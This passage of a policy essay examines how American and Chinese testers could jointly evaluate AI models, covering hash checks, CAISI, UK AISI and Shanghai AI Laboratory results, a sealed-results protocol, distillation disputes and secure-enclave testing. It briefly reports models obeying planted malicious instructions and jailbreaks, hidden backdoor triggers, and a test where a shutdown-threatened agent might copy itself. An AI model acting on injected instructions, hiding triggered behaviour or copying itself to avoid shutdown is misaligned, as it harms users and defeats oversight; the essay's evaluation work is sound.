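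A record that omits the tasks or prompts explains a result but doesn't let anybody repeat it. The two countries could therefore keep two sets of tests. They would use public tasks, recorded in full, to find out how well their testers agree, and private tasks to make their own decisions about dangerous abilities. Agreement on the public set would show that both teams could run a model properly, count its successes in the same way and find their own mistakes, but it would not prove that the private tests were any good.

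The two teams would also need a grader that both could use. If the American team graded answers with a closed American model, the Chinese team might be unable to run it, and the developer could change or withdraw it before anyone repeated the test. An open-weight grader with a fixed version would solve both problems, provided that bilingual people from both teams checked it by grading a sample of the answers themselves before seeing its verdicts.

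Before running a test, each team should complete the fields that describe its method, and it should date any later change. Otherwise a team could try several temperatures or grading rules, report only the one that gave the most convenient score, and still describe it accurately.

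## Running parallel tests on the same open-weight models

American and Chinese testers can find out how closely their results agree without asking anyone for access, because both can download an open-weight model on the same day and run it on their own computers. They only need to make sure they are testing the same thing.

### Confirming that the files match

The usual way to check that two teams have the same model is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from files. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one number among billions changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A large model comes as many files, so each team would compute a hash for every file and compare lists. The lists should include the small files that set how the model splits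 up text and formats a conversation, because changing these can alter its answers.

Matching hashes show that both teams started with the same files, but not that they ran them the same way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre ran this Chinese model with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve customers the 8-bit version. If a Chinese team downloaded the 16-bit files, the hashes would differ. But if both teams downloaded the 16-bit files and one compressed them while loading, the hashes would still match.

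CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the scores Z.ai reported on two public tests. Rival teams could also run a few dozen harmless prompts with randomness turned off and compare the answers. Using different chips can change a few words in the answers, but a serious configuration error would probably be obvious.

Some teams can download a model but lack the machines to run it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes running most open-weight models on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which have at most 640 gigabytes of memory combined. The DeepSeek models the laboratory tested have 685 billion parameters, which take up about 685 gigabytes even at 8 bits each. That is probably why it used DeepSeek's own online service for them. A team that relies on a developer's service has no files to hash and must trust the developer to serve the published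 model. A first exercise should therefore use a model that both teams can host themselves.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

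The differences in security were larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

In December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found that Kimi agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

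CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It calculated this gap using item response theory, a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), or 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

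DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI arrived at the "eight months" by matching DeepSeek's model to an American model of similar ability, GPT-5. The single figure leaves out a lot of variation between benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6, but an estimated 32% on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

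Two allied governments studied GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the same result on different hacking tasks. The institute used 70 of its own, allowing five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

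On longer attacks in a simulated company network, however, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than individual tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. The American and British methods are not fully independent, since CAISI ran its tests with the British institute's Inspect software, but the two teams used mostly different tasks and reached similar conclusions about the same Chinese model.

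UK AISI and CAISI then examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. They therefore had no public files to compare, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

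The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known weaknesses in Chrome into working attacks. CAISI's own report from the same month gives 21.4%. The difference is small and neither document explains it, but it shows that even close partners can publish different figures for the same model on the same public test.

### Chinese tests of American models

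Chinese institutions have also tested American models, though they could reach the closed ones only through the developers' online services. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study covered 18 models, half of them American, and seven kinds of risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory sorted most of the results into green, yellow, and red zones. Developers could release a green model with routine monitoring, would need stronger protections for a yellow one, and should suspend work on a red one.

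No model reached the red zone, and none reached yellow for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for manipulation. Most were green for deception and self-replication, except for some reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks and said these risks needed more detailed study.

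Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas in February. They chose eight Chinese models and five American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the American models, only Google's Gemma 3 was open-weight. They added 32 simulated environments for hacking and a scenario in which an agent threatened with shutdown might copy itself. On Cybench, the models solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering.

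Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner on the original framework, monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in Concordia's 2025 tests of safeguards. Of all models, 40% scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. In *AI Safety in China*, Concordia announced a second version of its monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

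CAISI and Concordia used different tests, so nobody can compare their scores directly. But both found that leading American models generally had stronger safeguards, and Concordia had no obvious commercial or political reason to favor them.

### The one model both sides have scored

DeepSeek R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, appears to be the only model for which American and Chinese testers have both published scores on the same tests. They have three benchmarks in common, and the American scores come from the table CAISI published with its report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

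| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | 25.0% | 35.5% | 10.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 69.7% | 81.3% | 11.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subjects) | 83.6% | 89.0% | 5.4 points |

The difference in Cybench scores could be due to chance. The Shanghai laboratory ran each puzzle once, so its 25% means the model solved ten of the 40. A model that solves 30% of such puzzles on average could score 14 points higher or lower on a set of 40 by chance. CAISI's 35.5% is not a whole number of puzzles out of 40, so CAISI probably averaged several attempts at each puzzle or used a different selection.

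The set-ups may also have differed. The Shanghai team allowed only 30 messages per puzzle, and strong models sometimes ran out before finding an answer. For comparison, CAISI allowed 300 messages per task when it ran ExploitBench in 2026. The Shanghai team also gave the model minimal hints, let it use the internet, and accepted up to three answers.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference on GPQA. CAISI's table doesn't list the version of GPQA it used, but its later reports list Diamond. If both teams used Diamond's 198 questions, their scores differ by about 23 correct answers, which is more than chance would usually produce. On the full MMLU-Pro, chance would normally move a score by less than one point, so the 5.4-point difference almost certainly has another cause, unless CAISI used a much smaller sample.

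One possible cause is that the two teams obtained the model differently. The Shanghai laboratory used DeepSeek's online service, while CAISI downloaded Chinese models and hosted them itself, according to its 2026 reports. The laboratory also took existing scores from its OpenCompass leaderboard where it could, so it may not have rerun every general test for the study. Giving both teams the same model files, settings and questions could show whether these differences are the cause.

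CAISI's scores for DeepSeek's model are higher than the Chinese state-backed laboratory's on all three benchmarks, which suggests that CAISI was not trying to make the model look weak. The higher scores do not show that CAISI compared the two countries' models fairly, because a generous set-up could raise every model's score. Checking this would require an American model that both studies tested, and there is none. In the Shanghai laboratory's results, R1-0528 had the highest hacking score of all 18 models, one puzzle ahead of three American models. It trails GPT-5, gpt-oss and Opus 4 in CAISI's table, but the Shanghai laboratory did not test those three.

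### Whether the tests serve competition

The American government has given good reason to suspect that CAISI's reports serve competition as well as safety. When CAISI published its DeepSeek study, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear "that American AI dominates". The study also compared prices and downloads, which matter to companies competing for customers but are little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

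The technology news site The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one.

Some Chinese commentators take the argument further. In *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), editors at the journal 文化纵横 introduced a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and wrote that Americans ultimately use such "security threats" to lobby their government to suppress China. They were not writing about CAISI's tests, but those tests could easily raise the same suspicion. The think tank had asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, which would leave little time to check the results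 with anyone.

Congress also mixes commercial and security aims. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It warns that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and recommends building an American alternative.

CAISI's published reply to the charge of bias is brief. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it says that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. This answers the suspicion that it ran many tests and kept the ones that DeepSeek failed, but it doesn't explain why CAISI chose those benchmarks or why it gave each of the five subject areas equal weight.

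CAISI's conduct in its tests is better evidence of good faith. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and says the scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency interested only in making Chinese models look bad would probably have left out the prompt and these results.

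The comparison of safeguards is more open to dispute. CAISI tested the American closed models in 2026 with the filters used in their public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters. This is a fair comparison of what users of each model would encounter, since GLM-5.2 comes without filters when downloaded. It is a weaker test of which developer trained its model better to refuse. CAISI notes that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

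Much of the disagreement is about the private benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 44% and 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because models have seen many public questions during training, which makes weaker models look better than they are on public tests. It may also be wider because PortBench happens to suit American models. CAISI's critics cannot tell which explanation is right, because they cannot see the questions. If each side wrote half of a new test and kept its half secret until both teams had run it, they could see whether a model did worse on all the new questions or only on the other country's.

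### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, team A in Washington and team B in Shanghai download the same model and run the same 200 tasks, once each. Team A records 80 successes (40%) and team B records 104 (52%), a gap of 12 percentage points. The teams then compare their results task by task.

| | B succeeded | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| A failed | 40 | 80 | 120 |
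| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

The two teams got the same outcome on 144 tasks, so the gap between their results comes entirely from the other 56, where only one team succeeded. If the gap were due to luck, each team would be about equally likely to have the success on any of those tasks, and the split would be roughly 28 to 28. The actual split was 40 to 16. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in 1,000 exercises.

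A paired analysis also gives a range for the size of the gap. The standard error is √(40 + 16 − (40 − 16)²/200)/200, or about 3.6 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 5 to 19 points. If the teams had exchanged only their totals and treated the two sets of runs as unrelated, the interval would have been wider, about 2 to 22 points. The paired interval is too narrow if many of the tasks are near copies of one another, because 200 similar tasks provide less evidence than 200 different ones.

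With the same proportions but only 40 tasks, as in Cybench, the interval would run from about −4 to 28, and the teams could not tell whether their results really differed.

Since chance is an unlikely cause, A and B should compare their set-ups, starting with the 40 tasks that the model solved only in B's run. If A finds in its logs that the model reached its token limit on 25 of them, A should rerun all 40 under both the old limit and a higher one. The model may solve some tasks simply because it gets another try, so A should attribute only the difference between the two reruns to the higher limit.

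Teams can also disagree on individual tasks when their totals are equal. If 40 tasks had succeeded only for A and another 40 only for B, the two scores would have been identical although the teams disagreed on two-fifths of the tasks. The model might simply give different answers on different runs, or each team's set-up might suit different tasks. Running the whole set twice would help to separate these explanations, since each team could see how often its own results changed.

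### How to run the exercise

Two governments that distrust each other need a procedure that makes it hard for either to adjust its results after seeing the other's. The procedure below requires no shared laboratory or access to closed models.

1. The teams choose one Chinese and one American open-weight model that both can host, and compare hashes. CAISI has already tested the American gpt-oss, and Liu and colleagues have tested Gemma 3, so neither side would be doing anything very new.

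2. They fix the tasks, settings, scoring rules and statistical analysis in a dated plan. Each side contributes half the tasks, in both languages where language matters. The plan also states how many runs each team will do and when it may exclude one.

3. Each team runs the tasks twice over, first with common settings and then with whatever settings it thinks will get the best performance from the model. It keeps a log of every run, including failures caused by its own machines.

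4. Each team seals its results before seeing the other's. It puts the scores and logs in a file with a long random string, computes the file's hash and sends only the hash.

5. Once both hashes have arrived, the teams exchange the files and check that they match. They publish both sets of scores on a date agreed in the plan, whether or not the scores agree.

6. They investigate every gap that the analysis says is unlikely to be chance, and publish the causes they find along with any gap they cannot explain.

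The two rounds in the third step test different things. If the teams get similar results under common settings, both can probably run a test competently. If one team then elicits much more capability from the model with its own settings, it has a better elicitation method, and the other side learns that such a method exists. The governments can decide separately whether to share it.

The random string in the fourth step stops the other team from guessing the score. Without it, a team that received a hash of a score between 0 and 200 could hash all 201 possible scores and find the one that matched. A third party such as Singapore's institute could hold the sealed files instead, but then both sides would have to trust it not to leak them.

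Sealing prevents a team from changing its numbers after seeing the other side's, but not from secretly running the test 20 times and sealing the run it likes best. The main protection against that is that the other side can run the same tasks with the same settings. If nobody could reproduce a team's result, the team would look dishonest or incompetent.

A fixed publication date prevents either side from suppressing an embarrassing finding, which is probably the hardest part for both governments to accept. The plan would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, but the teams could still publish the scores and withhold the logs. Delaying publication so the developer can fix the model would achieve less than it does for a closed model, because a fix would not reach the copies already downloaded.

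Cost should not be a serious obstacle, and even CAISI could probably afford the tests. On tasks that the models solved reliably, UK AISI estimated an average cost of $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Running 200 such tasks once would cost about $1,200 for GLM-5.2 and $56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Harder tasks and repeated runs would cost more, but the computing would still cost much less than the salaries of the people who write the tasks and read the logs.

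### What open-weight results leave out

Two teams running the same 200 tasks could agree and both be wrong. If a model contains a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, both teams will miss it unless a task happens to include that phrase. Each side should therefore keep running its own tests too, including the kind of backdoor searches that CAISI already runs.

China may also publish fewer of its best models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, an Australian newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then announced in July 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" that month, but the newsletter warns that the slogan covers more than publishing weights. In October, Concordia AI concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight models. There are plenty of open-weight models to test for now, but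 a programme that depended on the latest ones could lose its test material if Beijing or a single company changed its policy.

The larger limit is that the strongest models are closed. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control over what the target program runs, the most serious result on the benchmark, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. A testing method that brings out everything a weaker model can do may miss much of what a stronger one can do, for example because the stronger model needs more time or better tools to show its extra ability.

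UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that open-weight tests give a delayed picture of what closed models can do. But that range comes from matching only two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testers studying only open-weight models would have had no direct evidence of that jump when it happened.

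## Limiting what testing gives away

Tests of closed models would show what tests of open-weight models miss, but they would also put more information at risk. Before an exchange, officials need to decide which information is worth protecting and which would do little harm if shared with a rival.

### Four risks of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways a country could harm itself by cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to commit sabotage.

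They think testing is unlikely to advance the general frontier directly, because it measures a model without improving it. But once a hard test exists, developers work to raise their scores. That would be bad if the test measured hacking ability, but could be useful if it measured how well a model refuses criminal requests.

A rival could gain more from elicitation techniques. The paper's example is telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers find the instruction valuable, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. A good numerical test of a dangerous ability could also help a rival trying to build that ability measure its progress.

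How much sensitive information a test exposes depends on what it measures. Testing whether a model could attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, but testing for false or biased statements does not.

Opportunities for sabotage depend on how closely the two sides work together. Writing test questions together carries limited risk, but testing a model together may give visitors special access to the model and the machines running the test, and a visitor could tamper with either. Each country already suspects the other's products. CAISI looks for backdoors in Chinese models, and Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

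### Whether testing is harder ground

Bucknall and colleagues say rivals need not avoid cooperating on tests, but judge this harder than cooperating on research into verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre) or shared protocols (written procedures and best practices). Verification mostly involves confirming existing claims, and protocols are mostly a record of what everyone already knows.

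This judgement is convincing for joint testing of a closed model and for exchanging unpublished elicitation methods. It hardly applies to publishing methods or comparing the settings for a public benchmark. A document specifying how many attempts a tester should allow is a protocol, so the "best practices" Bessent mentioned could all fall within the easier category.

Parallel testing of an open-weight model is also safer than the general judgement suggests, because neither side has to visit the other and both can choose harmless tasks. Bucknall and colleagues themselves think cooperating on evaluation software avoids the main risks of sharing methods, and they say much the same about testing the systems that monitor and control a model.

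Mutual recognition requires the most trust of the six levels, but it might reveal little once running, because each state would send the other only short findings. Most leaks would come earlier, while the two sides were learning enough about each other's methods to rely on them. The risk of leaks is therefore probably highest during joint testing, one level below recognition.

Verification research is not always the easier choice either. The paper acknowledges that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weaknesses, and that a rival could plant a backdoor in a checking system to fake compliance later. Two teams would risk less by comparing scores on a harmless public test.

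### What a tester may reveal

The table shows how valuable different kinds of information are to a rival. The times are rough judgements because nobody has measured how quickly the information loses its value.

| What the tester reveals | Who gains most | How long it stays valuable | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods | Developers whose models have untapped ability | Months, until others find the method | Harmless tasks; report the gain in score and keep the technique |
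| Biological questions and answers | People seeking a weapon; developers who want to pass the test | Years | Harmless substitutes; secure computing |
| Hacking tasks | Attackers; developers who want to pass the test | Until defenders repair the flaws; longer for general techniques | Public tasks; delayed release |
| A model's measured abilities | The rival's developers and military planners | Until the rival's own models catch up | Summary results |
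| Unrepaired weaknesses in safeguards | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Until the developer repairs them; indefinitely for downloaded copies | Delayed release, after telling the developer |
| The tester's worries and blind spots | The rival's intelligence services | Possibly years | Broad categories; invented targets |
| A closed model's outputs | The rival's developers | Until they have a model as good | Scores only; a neutral host or secure computing |

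How useful an elicitation method is to another developer depends on that developer's model. A method that keeps a model on track for hours would help a developer a lot if its model nearly manages that already, but very little if its model fails in the first minute. As in a parallel test, two teams could compare how many points their best methods add without sharing the methods. They should keep the methods private even if the task is ordinary software repair, because a method that works for that may also work for hacking.

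Biological questions stay dangerous for longer than hacking tasks, because a software company can fix the flaw a hacking task relies on, but there is no equivalent fix for facts about a pathogen. The answer key is often more sensitive than the questions because specialists have verified it. A harmless substitute might ask the model to plan similar laboratory work with an ordinary organism. This provides weaker evidence, since a model could do well on it and still lack the specific knowledge a weapon requires.

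Models can also learn test questions by accident, if a developer unintentionally includes questions sent to its servers in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

A score by itself can also give away useful information. If CAISI told Beijing that an unreleased American model could complete a network attack that no Chinese model could, Chinese developers would learn that the goal was within reach. That information would lose its value as Chinese models caught up, perhaps in four to eight months, which is how far behind the British and American estimates put them. A broad rating, like the Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones, would give the warning without most of the detail. Sharing scores gives away less after a model is released, because developers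 usually publish many themselves.

Testers should report weaknesses in safeguards to the developer before anyone else. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes British specialists finding such weaknesses and helping companies strengthen their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact between the company and the US and UK governments' testers during critical phases. Testers could tell a rival government about a weakness after it is fixed, but they might disclose only how serious it was, because a trick that no longer works on one model may work on another.

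A list of tests also shows what its author fears. If a government asked whether a model could disable one particular make of water pump, a rival reading the list might conclude that the country's waterworks depended on that pump. Testing on invented networks, like the simulated company that UK AISI uses, avoids this problem.

Blind spots are harder to keep secret, because finding them is one of the main reasons to exchange methods. If Chinese testers pointed out a danger that American tests missed, CAISI would gain a better test, but Beijing would know that nobody had checked the American models already in use for that danger. Beijing would have that advantage only until CAISI ran the new test, and without the exchange CAISI might never have found the gap.

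### The distillation dispute

The outputs of a closed model are valuable because a developer can train another model on them. This practice, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 it became the subject of a serious dispute between the United States and China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it based these attributions on internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its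 traffic to it within 24 hours.

These details make the accusation more credible, but Anthropic holds the underlying records, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it used the episode to argue for chip export controls. Even if it identified the users correctly, the fact that there were millions of exchanges does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from those exchanges.

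American officials took up the dispute after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the model's release caused American technology shares to fall. Five days later Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, and raised the possibility of sanctions. The next day Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model*, he claimed that Moonshot had built a platform for switching between means of access to avoid detection. He also accused the company of obtaining advanced Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand.

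The public evidence was weaker. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. It also cites a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3's training data included text written by Claude. But Claude's answers also appear across the public internet, where any developer might collect them. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers said evidence for the distillation claims was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

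Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denied that it came from distillation, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. China's commerce ministry called the proposed sanctions a double standard, Xiao reports.

The two governments disagreed less in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American commerce officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitment. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* attributes this account to people familiar with the talks, whom Reuters interviewed.

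The same article describes a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industry, with encouragement from Beijing. This is probably the best public evidence that the practice is widespread, because the documents come from the Chinese organisations themselves. But the evidence mainly concerns smaller models for practical uses, so it does not settle how Moonshot built K3.

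The accusations continued in the autumn. Lin reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted further attempts by Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai), among others. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. But by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

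In a testing exchange, a test with 200 short answers would add almost nothing to what developers can already collect through customer accounts, but long tests of agents could add a lot. If a model attempts 200 tasks ten times each, with up to 300 messages per attempt (the limit CAISI set for ExploitBench), the logs could contain 600,000 messages. Counting a prompt and its reply as one exchange, that is 300,000 exchanges, twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

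Most attempts would be shorter than that. But the logs might show the model working without its safeguards or include its full reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. For closed models, American testers should therefore send only scores and short summaries to a rival and keep the logs. Distillation is not a concern with open-weight models, because anyone can produce the same outputs. The prompts in those logs might still reveal an elicitation method, though.

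### Tests in which neither side sees the other's material

In the past, one side in an outside test of a closed model had to take a risk. Either the testers gave the developer their questions or the developer gave them its weights, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, considers several arrangements, including one in which both sides trust a third party. The paper also raises the problem of how outsiders can know that secret questions are any good.

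Both sides would have to trust a neutral host, such as Singapore's institute, with their secrets. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer built so that even the machine's owner cannot read the data inside, reduces the need for that trust. The hardware produces a signed hash of the running software. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on, then send in the encrypted weights and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and deletes the rest.

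OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small test that used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, in place of a secret model and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret test data. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

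The trial hid the model's weights but not its architecture. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as proof that a government body and an AI company can jointly control a test. That conclusion seems fair, although neither side had a real secret at stake.

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that it had taken part in the first trials with real secrets. The trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. In one trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never shown to any model. In another, Singapore's institute used its own private prompts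 about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report gives no scores, so the trials provide evidence about the method but little evidence about Gemini's safety.

The 2026 report by Trask and colleagues acknowledges the weaknesses. Google's engineers found it too difficult to replace all the proprietary code, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Google's own services checked the signature that identified the software, and nobody outside Google could rebuild every layer of that software to confirm what it did. Larger models would need many connected chips, which the team has not yet tried. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than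 the computing.

AVERI could accept these weaknesses because it was working with a willing company, but a rival government probably couldn't. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. In a test of a leading American model, both companies would probably be American, and Beijing would probably suspect that Washington could force them to cooperate. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

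New hardware might eventually help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that would guarantee both parties that each learns only the final result. Rivals would have to trust the device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Even a perfect enclave cannot hide the results from the people who receive them. In the AVERI trial, the institute's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so a Chinese tester in the same position would get outputs that a developer could train on. A program inside the enclave could grade the answers instead and release only a score, but the Network's exercises showed that automatic graders make many mistakes. Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find, because a developer who cannot see a task cannot point out that it contains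 a broken link or names the wrong file.

American and Chinese testers would need an enclave only for closed models. They could first repeat the 2024 exercise with public stand-ins, to see whether their lawyers and engineers could agree on what to run. The American side may soon have some experience, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations. Singapore's institute already has experience with real secrets, which makes it a stronger candidate to host.

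### Whether the leader has more to lose

Bucknall and colleagues expect a country that leads in AI to hesitate to cooperate, because its rival might use what it learned to catch up. This fear is reasonable for elicitation methods and the outputs of closed models. The strongest closed models are American, so Chinese developers have more to gain from copying than American developers do.

The usual reply is that the leader also learns about the follower. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She also asked whether Washington wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks would give Chinese officials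 who read them good reason to say less.

The reply is only partly convincing. Americans can already study published Chinese models. Talks between testers could add things they cannot learn from the models, such as which dangers Chinese institutes look for and how they respond to alarming results. But Chinese testers would learn the same about the Americans, so the reply does not show that the United States would gain more than China.

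China also has technology it wants to protect. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register transfers of these technologies even before the list becomes final. It is unclear whether sharing a testing method would count as an export, but a cautious Chinese institute would probably ask first.

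The balance of gain and loss therefore depends on what is shared. The United States would probably lose by handing over raw outputs from its closed models but gain from a joint search for weaknesses in open-weight models, because many of the strongest are Chinese and criminals can use them against Americans. Neither side knows beforehand whose elicitation methods are better. They could start by sharing only how much their methods improve performance on harmless tasks, and discuss trading techniques only if the gains were similar.

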